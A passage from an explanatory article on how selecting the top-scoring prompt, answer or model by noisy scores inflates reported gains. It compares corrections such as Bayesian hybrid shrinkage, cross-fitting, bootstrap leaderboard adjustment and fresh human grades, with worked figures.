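Newer models and more complex methods can also produce inflated reports. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, which improves prompts by having a language model reflect on its failures, with the newer Qwen3.5-4B. When they started GEPA from its own best prompt and gave it 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

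Fresh test questions work well here because their errors are unrelated to the earlier selection and average out. With a reward model, new prompts remove only the chance error from the original prompts. The model's systematic errors remain, so a fresh measurement has to come from people, a checking program or another source that doesn't share those errors.

### Priors that give way to extreme scores

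A developer who can't afford new measurements could use a prior that yields when the data contradict it. At Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, propose one for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Ordinary shrinkage uses the same prior variance τ² for every test. Their method gives each test its own prior variance, which is larger when the result is far from the prior mean. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) work out the formulas in a longer paper of the same title. In the notation used here, the prior variance for a result U is

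$$v = \frac{(U-m)^2+\tau^2}{4},$$

and the shrinkage factor is v/(v + σ²). The estimate then differs from the raw result by

$$\frac{4\sigma^2\,|U-m|}{(U-m)^2+\tau^2+4\sigma^2}.$$

For large results, the denominator grows faster than the numerator, so the correction fades to zero. With m at 0 and both variances at 1, the two kinds of shrinkage compare as follows:

| Score | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
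|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

If the prior is right, the hybrid method loses accuracy where the optimizer's curse is strongest. The highest-scoring of 100 answers scores about 3.55 and has a true value of 1.77 on average, but the hybrid estimate for that score is 2.74. In return, the method preserves more of the score of a truly exceptional answer, which a narrow prior would have cut in half.

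Mudd and colleagues simulated three kinds of mistake: a wrong prior mean, true effects with heavier tails than the prior assumed, and selection by the company on a second outcome that the analysis ignored. Ordinary shrinkage did best when the prior was right, but the hybrid method was more robust to mistakes and beat the raw results in every setting. They then tested both methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated, so they could compare the first measurement with a second. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by 12% and the hybrid method by 21%.

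The real experiments are good evidence for A/B tests, where random assignment makes the standard error of each result fairly trustworthy, so an extreme result is more likely to reflect a real effect. For a reward model, an extreme score is often evidence of an unusually large error. If an answer scores 10 because of the flawed phrase in the earlier example, the hybrid estimate is 9.6, which is further from the truth than the 5 from ordinary shrinkage. The hybrid method protects against a prior that is too narrow for the true rewards, but it makes the estimate worse when the developer has underestimated the errors.

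Mudd and colleagues also explain that if the prior is correct and a company tests many different changes and launches the successful ones, the posterior means of those changes need no further correction for selection. Further correction is needed if the company tests a single change many times and uses only the tests that came out well. A developer who scored one answer with several reward models and kept only the highest score would be making the same mistake, whatever prior she used.

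### Corrections that need no prior

Several other corrections don't use a prior. Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulations of experiments with two treatments and found that no method was best in every case. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value. It chooses the winner with one part of the data, measures it with another, and then swaps the parts. When one treatment was far better than the other, the uncorrected average did best because luck seldom decided the winner.

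Shrinkage is not among the methods that Berman and colleagues recommend for reducing bias. Their simulations are a hard test for shrinkage because two treatments provide very little information about a prior.

They also warn that removing bias usually makes an estimate more variable. A manager who wants to know whether a new treatment beats the current one may get an unbiased estimate too imprecise to tell.

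Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, correct language model leaderboards without using a prior. They draw a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, with repetition, find the model that scores highest on it, and record how far that score exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. They repeat this thousands of times and adjust for the samples' smaller size to estimate how much selection inflates the top score.

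The correction was tested by splitting each of 14 benchmarks in half at random 200 times, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The average error in the top score was 2.38 percentage points before the correction and 0.73 after it. In a simulation with known true scores, the correction reduced the winner's average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55, because the correction removes most of the bias but leaves the remaining noise.

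The correction can also be too large. With two models whose true success rates were 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted about 0.18. Xu and colleagues add that the correction doesn't account for developers adjusting their models after seeing earlier results, a problem similar to that of reused questions in Hu and Tang's loops.

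Splitting a small data set to get a fresh measurement makes each half noisier than the whole. Hu and Tang tried a rule that picked a new instruction with half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions in total, the rule ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points below greedy acceptance over whole runs, and 6.4 ± 1.9 points below for the larger model on TREC. Fresh measurements were more useful for reporting a gain than for deciding which instructions to keep.

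### Using fresh grades to test the prior

A reward model's developer could have people grade only the winning answers. Suppose that in the 100-answer example a person's grade has an independent error with variance 1, the same as the reward model's. The grade alone has a mean squared error of 1, compared with 3.7 for the winner's raw score and 0.5 for shrinkage with the correct prior. If the prior mean is wrong by d, shrinkage has a mean squared error of 0.5 + d²/4, so a single grade is the better estimate when d exceeds 1.41.

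She can combine the grade with the posterior mean, which lowers the error to 0.33 if the posterior mean is correct. Combining them also makes a wrong prior less harmful, because the prior mean's weight falls from one half to one third.

Grades for winners from many prompts would also show how wrong the prior is. If its mean is too high by 1, the winners' grades will average 0.5 below their posterior means. With one grade for each of 100 winners, the standard error of that gap is about 0.12, so she would almost certainly notice it. A shrinkage factor that is too large would also make the winners' grades fall below their posterior means. To tell the two errors apart, she could grade some randomly chosen answers too. If the reward model's errors average zero, the scores of these answers average out at the true prior mean, so a wrong factor alone would leave no average gap among them, while a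 wrong mean would still leave a gap of 0.5.
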